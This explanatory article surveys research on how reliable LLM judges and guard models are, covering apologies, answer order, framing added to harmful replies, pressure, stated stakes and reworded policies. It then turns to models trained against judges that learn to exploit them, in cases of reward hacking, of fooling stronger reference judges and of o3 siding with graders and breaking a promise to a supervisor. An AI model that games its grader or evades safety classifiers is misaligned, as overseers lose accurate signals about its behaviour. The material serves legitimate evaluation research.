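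In the win-rate test, the larger judge was less swayed by apologies than the smaller one in the Llama, Claude, Mistral and Command R families, and the GPT-4 models hardly differed. But in three of those families, the larger judge was more swayed by the order of the answers. Swapping the order moved Llama 3 70B's win rates by 18 points and Llama 3 8B's by 4.

Larger judges also tended to agree more with the human annotators, though none did so more than 71% of the time. The annotators had a detailed rubric that the judges never saw, which may explain some of the disagreement. A judge's agreement with the annotators poorly predicted how steady its judgments were, and Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant argue that developers should measure both.

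The researchers also tried panels of judges that decide by majority vote. The best panel had only three members, Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and it did better than the panel of all the larger models. They chose these three partly because two of them had opposite preferences about order. Apologies and order still affected the panel, but less than they affected most single judges.

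### Harmful answers in a different style

Those judges are all general-purpose models from 2023 and 2024. Many developers instead use guard models, judges trained specifically to label text as safe or unsafe. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four guard models on 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers, which another model had rewritten as bullet points, news or a story. Human annotators labelled the rewritten answers and agreed almost perfectly with the original labels. The table shows the share of harmful answers that each judge missed.

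| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier, 13 billion | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

Each answer is worth two points, so the HarmBench classifier missed 12 more harmful answers when they read like stories, and WildGuard missed five more. These two judges and ShieldGemma also flagged fewer harmless answers in story form, so part of the effect was general leniency towards stories. The largest of the four judges was affected most and Llama Guard 3 hardly at all, but these models differ in training as well as size.

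Zhou, Ye and colleagues, a different group from the one behind JudgeBiasBench, ran a stricter test in September 2026 (*Style Over Substance*). They left each reply unchanged and added a fixed sentence or two before or after it. The replies came from JailbreakBench, a public collection of attempts to make chatbots break their safety rules, and half were harmful. The table gives flip rates for three of the additions to harmful replies. A flip means the judge changed its verdict to safe.

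| Judge | Brief refusal | Claim of an educational purpose | Show of ethical reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 19.9% | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o mini, told to grade only content | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3% | 12.3% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

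Most judges hardly changed their verdicts, and the two that did had different weaknesses. Random variation between runs does not fully explain either judge's flips. When the researchers scored each altered reply three times and took the majority verdict, GPT-4o mini's flip rate for the brief refusal fell only from 19.9% to 18.2%. Llama Guard 4 gave the same wrong verdict all three times in nearly every case. Human annotators checked 100 flips from across the experiment and confirmed that the judge was wrong in 90. In the other ten, the benchmark had mislabelled the reply.

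Zhou, Ye and colleagues reported separately on additions that changed only the tone, such as disclaimers and moralising, because a refusal or a claimed purpose also adds a statement and is arguably more than style. The tone-only additions flipped about 2% of verdicts for the two vulnerable judges and at most 0.6% for the other language models. They sometimes made a judge stricter. With a disclaimer in front, Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged ten harmful replies that it had previously missed and cleared none that it had previously flagged.

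The steadiest judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, reasons before its verdict, while the others were limited to answers of a few words. Reasoning may have helped, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did nearly as well without it, so a safety judge evidently doesn't need to reason to resist these additions. The study didn't test the largest models, so it can't show whether size helps.

### Written criteria against reasoning

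The biggest improvement in that experiment came from new instructions. GPT-4o mini's original prompt already included a warning that a reply is unsafe if it refuses and then supplies the details, but the model still judged about a fifth of those replies safe. A shorter prompt instructed the model to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing and to look only for specific, usable harmful content. With the same model and replies, the flip rate for the brief refusal fell from 19.9% to 1.7%.

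Accuracy shows a similar pattern. On RewardBench's safety questions, Jayarao and colleagues compared a plain prompt with reasoning and with a written rubric.

| Judge | Plain prompt | With reasoning | With a rubric, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 47.77% | 48.11% | 43.99% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.59% | 71.69% | 84.46% |
| Qwen3-4B | 84.19% | 87.70% | 95.34% |

For the 4-billion-parameter model, the rubric added about 11 points and reasoning added 3.5. In maths and code, where reasoning had helped a great deal, a rubric added less than two points. The smallest model was near chance on safety regardless of which aids it was given, so a judge needs some ability before a rubric can help.

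Reasoning also made the 4-billion-parameter model's safety verdicts only a little steadier. Across five changes, including a swapped order and a false claim of majority support, the model kept its verdict 0.5 to 4.5 percentage points more often with reasoning. Jayarao and colleagues didn't test padding on safety questions or whether the rubric protected the judge against any cue.

In their view, the rubrics worked because judging safety means applying a policy. Their rubrics define a proper refusal, penalise answers that hedge or amplify the harm, and warn against refusing harmless requests. A judge can't work out by thinking longer where a particular developer has chosen to draw the line between general information and dangerous detail.

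The size of the rubric's gain is less certain. The researchers wrote a separate rubric for each part of RewardBench, and some safety sections contain only requests that a chatbot should refuse, or only requests that it should answer. A rubric written for such a section can reveal which answer should win. The GPT-4o mini result doesn't have this problem, because the judge used the same instructions for harmful replies and for refusals.

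In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave judges a written safety policy and records of what AI agents had done, and asked whether the agents had complied. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of the verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. So in many of these cases, the right verdict depends on the policy.

But a judge can also react to how the policy is written. Weng and colleagues tested this by rewording the policy, with three annotators agreeing that the meaning stayed the same. They then subtracted the changes in verdicts that occurred when they simply reran the judge with the original wording.

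| Judge | All equivalent rewordings | Exceptions moved to the front |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.6% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.8% | −0.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the only judge here that the researchers class as frontier-scale, was no more likely to change its verdict after a rewording than on a rerun. They still call it fragile, because 31% of its changes came on clear-cut cases where the rewording kept the policy's meaning. That seems harsh, because reruns alone changed about 6% of its verdicts, and the changes after rewording look like the same ordinary randomness. The result suggests that capability helps, but it comes from only one model, and GPT-5.4 mini wasn't far behind. With a second policy, GPT-5.4 mini went from the smallest effect among the four cheaper judges to the largest.

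### Pressure and consequences

*Jagged Judges* (2026) offers one of the few comparisons of reasoning and size among recent frontier models. In it, researchers at Meta asked nine judges for a verdict and then pushed back for up to ten turns by expressing doubt, arguing the opposite, claiming expertise, or saying that three independent reviewers disagreed. In the hardest version, another language model made up new objections as it went.

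The figures below show how often each judge kept its original verdict, averaged across all kinds of pressure and eight tests of safety and toxicity.

| Comparison | Judge | Verdicts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off or on | Grok-4.1 | 64% |
| | Grok-4.1 Reasoning | 86% |
| Smaller or larger | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% |
| Smaller or larger | Gemini 3 Flash | 82% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79% |

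The larger model was no steadier in either family, but reasoning made Grok much steadier, with the reasoning version doing better on all eight tests. The three judges that ran with reasoning on, this version of Grok and the two Gemini models, were the steadiest of the nine. Something else in Google's training could explain the Gemini results, but together with the Grok comparison they are fairly good evidence that reasoning helps a safety judge stay steady. When the task was to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text, however, the reasoning version of Grok kept slightly fewer of its verdicts than the ordinary one.

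Keeping a verdict under pressure is only good if the verdict is right. In the datasets with known answers, 56% to 63% of the changes under scripted pressure were from right to wrong, and the researchers conclude that judges give in to pressure more than they reconsider. But a judge that was right 60% of the time and changed its verdicts at random would produce about the same figure, so the pressure may have carried no useful information. The tests also used borderline cases, which makes judges look less steady than they would be on ordinary ones.

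A cue that nobody argues for may be harder to resist. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) added one sentence to the judge's instructions, telling it that low scores would get the chatbot retrained, that low scores would get it permanently shut down, or that high scores would get it released to millions of users. The effect was clearest on subtly harmful answers to prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The table shows the share of those answers that each judge called unsafe, and how many percentage points the share fell with each added sentence.

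| Judge | No added sentence | Retraining | Shutdown | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 6.0 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 38.7% | 6.0 | 5.3 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 33.1% | 7.1 | 2.3 | 9.8 |

All nine figures are decreases, though each is based on only 150 answers. Neither the very large model nor the reasoning model was steadier than Qwen2.5-72B. Gupta and colleagues had expected the promise of release to make judges stricter, since a mistake would reach millions of people. It made them more lenient too, so the judges don't seem to have weighed the consequences sensibly. The researchers didn't test an irrelevant sentence, so some of the leniency may be a reaction to any extra text about scores.

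DeepSeek-R1-32B wrote its reasoning before its verdict, but a keyword search of 4,560 of its chains of thought found no mention of retraining, shutdown, release or any other stakes. This is more troubling than most results in which judges fail to mention a cue, because most of those tests ask for the verdict first. It may also explain why reasoning helped Grok but not this judge. When somebody objects to a verdict, the judge has to address the objection, and reasoning can help it find the flaw. R1 never mentioned the background sentence about the stakes in its reasoning, so it had no opportunity to reject that sentence there.

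### Asking the opposite question

The wording of a question can sway a judge. A consistent judge that says yes when asked whether a text is toxic should say no when asked whether it is non-toxic. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) put such pairs of questions to 14 judges in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*. For harmful requests, they asked whether a response provided usable guidance and then whether it avoided providing any. Every judge had to think step by step before answering. The table shows how often ten of them contradicted themselves.

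| Judge | Guidance for harm | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.1% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.4% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.7% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 12.7% | 70.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 10.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.0% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 5.5% |
| o4-mini | 11.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.7% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5 | 10.7% | 2.1% |

Larger size helps at first. The larger Llama model contradicted itself about a fifth as often as the smaller one on guidance for harm. But on that task Qwen2.5 stopped improving at around 32 billion parameters, and GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o. The reasoning model o4-mini didn't beat GPT-4o either, although the prompt had GPT-4o write out some reasoning too. Qwen2.5-14B's 70.9% on toxicity is a strange exception that shows how badly one model can fail on one wording.

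Randomness accounts for little of this. GPT-5-mini gave inconsistent answers in 0.8% of cases when the question stayed the same, compared with an average of 5.7% across the study's four tasks when the question changed. However, the harm questions aren't perfect opposites. A vague response may neither provide usable guidance nor quite avoid it, so a judge could reasonably answer no to both questions. This may be why contradictions were more common on harm than on toxicity.

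GPT-5's explanations suggest a problem worse than vagueness, which is that its standard for "specific" shifted to fit the question. In one case, the request was for a video game that glorified violence against civilians. When asked whether the response gave usable guidance, GPT-5 answered yes and cited the response's specific design elements. When asked whether the same response avoided giving any, it also answered yes, because the description was only high-level. Each explanation is plausible by itself, so a developer who saw only one would have no reason to doubt it. A claimed majority had a similar effect on DeepSeek-R1, changing its standard for a good answer about the fictional captain.

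### Approving and opposing

Moral dilemmas have no answer key, but a model's answers to them can still be inconsistent. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gave ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 20 dilemmas on topics such as assisted dying and sacrificing one person to save others. Huang asked each model whether it approved of a course of action and, in a separate conversation, whether it opposed that action. A model that always said yes to both questions would score +1, one that always said no to both would score −1, and a consistent one would score 0.

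With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91, meaning it answered no to both questions nearly every time. It would therefore appear to reject or accept an action depending only on which question it was asked.

Comparing the two questions alone can't show whether the model dislikes the word "yes", prefers whichever option comes last, or is reluctant to affirm anything. Huang separated these explanations by changing the order of the options and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. Most of Sonnet 4.5's score came from the word (−0.70) and the rest from the order (−0.21). With neutral labels, it had no clear tendency to affirm or deny.

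With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna scored −0.08 on the yes-or-no questions and would pass an ordinary test of consistency. When neutral labels replaced "yes" and "no", it leaned towards affirming whatever the question proposed, by +0.42, the largest such effect among the models. An aversion to the word "yes" may have hidden this tendency in the ordinary test by offsetting it.

Neither size nor release date predicted which models were more consistent, and several of the newest had the hidden tendency to affirm. Reasoning had mixed effects. Word, order and label all affected Claude Opus 5's judgments with reasoning off, but these effects were small at its maximum reasoning setting. GPT-5.6 Luna kept its tendency to affirm at every reasoning setting and with every set of labels Huang tried.

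The models did have fairly stable moral views. Huang had them rate each course of action on a numerical scale, using 24 variations of scale and wording, and the ratings were much more consistent than the yes-or-no answers. Huang also let the models state a decision in their own words and had a second model record which course they had chosen. Models from two families, used as recorders, agreed on 99.3% of the statements that both scored, and the decisions matched the ratings well (median correlation 0.87). A developer who wants a moral verdict from a model can therefore avoid much of the problem by asking for a rating or a decision in the model's own words instead of a yes or no.

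## What happens when answers are optimised to please a stronger judge?

Most of the tests so far show how a judge reacts to a cue that a researcher chose. Developers also use judges to pick the best of many answers and to train models, and both uses favour whatever the judge overrates. A judge that is rarely wrong on ordinary pairs of answers can still do badly in these uses.

### Picking the best of many answers

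Suppose a judge scores each answer as

score = quality + b × style.

Style has a variance of 1 across the candidate answers, quality has a variance of s², and b is the number of points the judge adds for each unit of style. The judge scores n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Compared with the average candidate, the winner's expected style is

b × E[max of n] / √(s² + b²).

E[max of n] is the expected largest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 3.24 when n is 1,000. The scores have a standard deviation of √(s² + b²), so the top score is on average 3.24√(s² + b²) points above the mean. Style contributes a fraction b²/(s² + b²) of that difference, and dividing its contribution by b converts it from points to units of style.

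The table shows the results for a small bias, b = 0.1.

| Spread of quality, s | Chance of picking the worse of two random answers | Expected style, best of 1,000 | Quality gained, as a share of an unbiased judge's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.32 | 99.5% |
| 0.2 | 15% | 1.45 | 89% |
| 0.05 | 35% | 2.90 | 45% |

The judge has the same bias in every row. When the answers differ a lot in quality, it almost always picks the better of two, and its choice from 1,000 is only slightly more stylish than average. When the answers are close in quality (s = 0.2), an answer with the winner's expected style is more stylish than about 93% of the candidates. A benchmark built from pairs with a clear winner resembles the first case, but a developer choosing among many answers from one strong model is probably closer to the second. The judge still achieves 89% of the possible gain in quality in the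 second case, so a small bias changes the style of the chosen answers well before it does much harm to their quality.

The example assumes that quality and style are independent and normally distributed, that the judge's bonus for style never levels off, and that its scores contain no random noise. Noise would reduce the gains in both style and quality. If good answers also tended to be stylish, even an unbiased judge would pick stylish ones. The example also assumes that the candidates are independent answers from a fixed model, which is no longer true once the developer trains the model on the scores.

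### From picking answers to training on them

Picking the best of n answers can only find styles the model already produces, and it has diminishing returns. A million candidates would raise the winner's expected style score only about 50% more than a thousand would. Training can go further because each round builds on the changes made in the previous one.

Many of the experiments below use GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers to each question and training makes those that score above their average more likely. In the example above, style accounts for 1% of the variation in scores when s is 1, 20% when s is 0.2 and 80% when s is 0.05. If a model's answers to the same question become more similar in quality as it nears the limit of its ability, style will make up a growing share of what it learns.

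OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a small bias of this kind in the company's training. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward tended to score answers mentioning goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The reward applied only to training samples with the Nerdy instructions, but the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate in samples without them. OpenAI doesn't specify whether a language model supplied the reward.

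Optimising a prompt can have the same effect without any training. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote another model's instructions to raise the score a judge gave that model. The judge weighted certain keywords heavily, so the system made the model open every explanation with a block of them. The researchers had also tuned the judge until it matched human labels 80% of the time on 15 code repositories, but it matched them only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54.

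### Which biases does training find?

In real training, nobody knows an answer's true quality, so it is hard to tell when a model has started to exploit its judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a known bias to a judge. They added 0.5 to the judge's ordinary score when an answer contained a chosen feature. They tested four features: certain words, a blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. With each feature, they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions.

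In six of the eight runs, the model learned to use the feature to collect the bonus, while its ordinary score levelled off or fell. In the other two, it apparently produced the feature too rarely to learn that it earned the bonus. The six successful runs learned to exploit the feature between steps 68 and 478 of training, and tended to do so earlier when the feature had initially appeared more often in successful answers than in failed ones. Training rewards such a feature along with the good work it accompanies, so the feature becomes more common even before the model starts to exploit it. If this holds generally, biases towards length and tidy formatting will be among the first that models learn to exploit.

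Training with a bonus hurt the model's performance on a separate instruction-following test, where it scored between 23.7% and 27.3%, compared with 33.3% after training without one. However, 0.5 is a large bonus when the researchers counted any ordinary score above 0.5 as a success, so these runs provide little evidence about how quickly a model would find a slight bias.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) worked out which of a judge's existing weaknesses a model will exploit first. They studied 14 kinds of answer that contain no real work but are marked correct by some judges. For each kind, they multiplied how often the model produced it by how often the judge accepted it, and called the product its "exposure". If a judge accepts one kind of empty answer 90% of the time, but the model writes it once in 1,000 answers, the model earns 0.9 rewards per 1,000 answers from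 it. If the judge accepts another kind 20% of the time, but the model writes it once in 50 answers, the model earns four rewards per 1,000.

Across 36 main training runs with seven judges, the model exploited a weakness in 12. The first weakness it exploited was the one with the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the one the judge accepted most often in only six. The judges' ordinary accuracy did not predict exploitation. Of two closely related judges, the more accurate one was exploited in all three of its runs on hard questions, and the other in one of three.

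All 12 cases occurred on hard questions. On these, an empty answer that the judge accepts may be the only one in its group to earn a reward, so training reinforces it strongly. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule to block one weakness, but the model exploited another.

The experiment made these weaknesses easier to find than usual. The model almost never wrote such answers by itself (19 times in 174,760), so the researchers first trained it on examples of them. Without that preparation, 300 steps of training produced no exploitation. The answers were also empty rather than merely stylish. But the same reasoning should apply to style cues, which ordinary answers contain all the time. A judge's average susceptibility is a poor guide to the effect of training, because that effect depends on the judge's worst weakness among the things the model actually writes.

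### Do larger judges hold up better?

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models on school maths problems, using a range of judges that accepted or rejected each solution without reasoning or seeing the correct answer. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it initially accepted 80% of right answers. The table shows the results for the smallest model, which has 0.5 billion parameters and solved 33% of held-out problems before training.

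| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Model's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 44.9% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 26.5% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16.1% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 45.0% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.2% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 43.0% | 99% | 2% |
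| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 26.8% | 89% | 21% |

Within every family, the larger judge accepted fewer wrong answers and did less harm to the model's accuracy. Size was a poor predictor across families, since judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters ended up accepting from 47% to 89% of wrong answers. Even the best of them accepted about three times as many wrong answers as at the start.

The model had learned to write fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes in them. For example, the largest Qwen judge accepted a 1.5-billion-parameter model's solution in which every step is correct except the last, which adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31 instead of 41.

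None of the judges clearly improved either model's accuracy. When Wang rewarded right answers directly, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so that model had room to improve. The smaller model's gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

Wang also asked what determines how badly training fools a judge, the judge's own ability or its lead over the model being trained. The distinction matters because judges and models are both improving. If only the lead matters, a better judge will be no harder to fool when the model has improved just as much. One comparison suggests that the judge's own ability matters more. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a bigger lead over the smallest model than the 7-billion one had over the 1.5-billion model, yet training fooled the smaller judge sooner and more thoroughly. But Wang tested only 12 combinations of judge and model,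 too few to formally separate the two explanations, and the judge was smaller than the model in only one of them.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition maths, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as its judge. The model started slightly below the judge's level and soon passed it. Its scores from the judge then kept rising while its accuracy fell and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. This happened faster with an even weaker judge.

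Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. The critic argued to the judge that each solution was wrong and earned points when the judge agreed. The model's peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7% and lasted through many more training steps. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

However, the critic needed its own restrictions. In early runs, its critiques grew much longer during training, and it won on almost every question by exploiting the judge's preference for length, which no one had pointed out. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which made them somewhat less clear.

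### Training against judges that reason

The judges in Wang's experiments gave their verdicts without reasoning first. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind RM-Bench, tested whether reasoning protects a judge when it is used to train other models, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their reference judge was a strong reasoning model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and they treated its scores as correct. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers used these scores to train smaller Qwen3 judges. Some judges learned to predict the score directly. Others first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning and were then trained further with reinforcement learning. The researchers then used each judge to train three other models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps.

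Before this training began, the two kinds of judge agreed with the reference judge almost equally well. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and the 8-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 89.3.

Judges with and without reasoning had very different effects on the models trained against them. Models trained against judges without reasoning came to earn nearly perfect scores from those judges, but their scores from the reference judge eventually collapsed. This happened with judges of every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, though with larger judges the reference scores peaked higher and collapsed later.

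When models were trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, their scores from the reference judge kept rising, slowly at first and then steeply after about 700 to 1,000 steps. Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that one of the models had learned a way of writing that misled the reference judge too, even though rising scores from that judge would usually count as success. The model wrote this way in all of the more than 100 answers they inspected. They rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to warn against this kind of answer, but the judge still failed to detect it.

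The answers also misled GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in the training. It compared each model's answers with a baseline's on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark. On creative writing, the trained model, a Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just behind OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on hard prompts. But a version trained against a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, about level with o3 on both.

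So an 8-billion-parameter model, trained by a judge half its size, learned to mislead judges far more capable than itself. The likely reason is that the small judge had learned to reason like the reference judge and so shared its blind spots. With fewer weaknesses of its own for the model to exploit, training continued until it reached the ones they had in common. Two further tests support this explanation:

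- Reasoning judges that never saw the reference judge's reasoning, and learned only from its scores, failed in the same way as judges without reasoning.
- Judges that learned from shorter reasoning did worse. Those trained on traces of about 43 tokens let their models go wrong more severely than those trained on about 200, and neither kind matched the judges trained on about 980.

Written criteria helped judges considerably in several earlier experiments, but they did not solve this problem. When the reference judge wrote a rubric for each question, the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the reference judge slightly more often (89.7 instead of 87.8), but the models it trained still learned to exploit it. A rubric can evidently make a judge more accurate on ordinary answers without removing the weaknesses that models learn to exploit during training.

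### Models that learn what the grader wants

In the experiments so far, a model could have found a judge's weakness by accident and repeated whatever scored well. A more capable model might form a view of what its grader rewards and aim for that directly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether models do this.

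They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and style guides, according to which graders reward one way of writing code and users prefer the opposite. A second copy read documents with the preferences reversed. If the model follows the grader, the two copies should write different code. The measure of this tendency is

rate of the feature when the grader likes it − rate when the grader dislikes it.

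The features were stylistic, such as whether the code used single or double quotation marks. The test covered four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often. When the documents set users against the company's leadership instead, the gap changed little, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to any authority.

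The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes a more serious choice, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late version of o3 broke it 87% of the time after reading documents saying that graders reward finished tasks and leadership wants honesty, but 9% of the time when the documents said that graders reward honesty and leadership wants finished tasks. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

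Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. On one coding feature, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in a version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

The evidence on how the tendency grows comes from a single training run, mostly on short coding tasks, and the fictional grader ran automatic checks on code, so it is only indirect evidence about judges that assess essays or advice. In a separate report, OpenAI found that models from o3 onwards also reasoned more about how their work would be graded as capability training went on. If this carries over to judges, a model could guess that a judge prefers headings and try them, without first discovering the preference by chance. It would then write in the rewarded style more often from the start. In Lyu and colleagues' terms, this would raise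 the style's exposure even if the judge's bias stayed the same.

### Will judges improve faster than the answers they grade?

The optimistic reading of these results is that the problem will disappear as judges improve. Flip rates have already fallen since GPT-3.5, and Wang found that larger judges were harder to fool within every family. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) had similarly found that models exploit larger reward models less. If only the judge's own ability matters, each new generation of judges should be safer to train against, even when the models they train also improve.

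The other reading is that judges and models improve together, and that training keeps exploiting whatever bias remains. In the worked example, the winner's style depends only on the ratio of b to s. Suppose a new generation of judges halves b from 0.1 to 0.05. If answers have meanwhile become so uniformly good that s has fallen from 1 to 0.2, the expected style of the best of 1,000 rises from 0.32 to 0.79. The new judge would pick more stylised answers even though benchmarks would show it to be less biased.

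For judges used in training, the second reading currently has somewhat better support. Every non-reasoning judge that Liu and colleagues tested eventually failed, whatever its size, and a much smaller model misled the strong reference judge. Kenton and colleagues also expect developers to use models from one generation to judge the next, which would leave the judge always a generation behind. But no experiment here improved judges and models together over several generations, and the judges used in training were small or deliberately weak.

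All of these experiments also kept the judge fixed, whereas a developer who notices a problem can change it. OpenAI removed the reward that had favoured goblins and filtered the creature words out of its training data. Users' complaints had prompted a first check in November 2025, but the company didn't find the cause until the following spring, when GPT-5.5 was already in training and had picked up the habit too. Frequent mentions of goblins are also unusually easy to spot, and developers would be much less likely to notice that a model had learned to sound slightly more thorough than it is.
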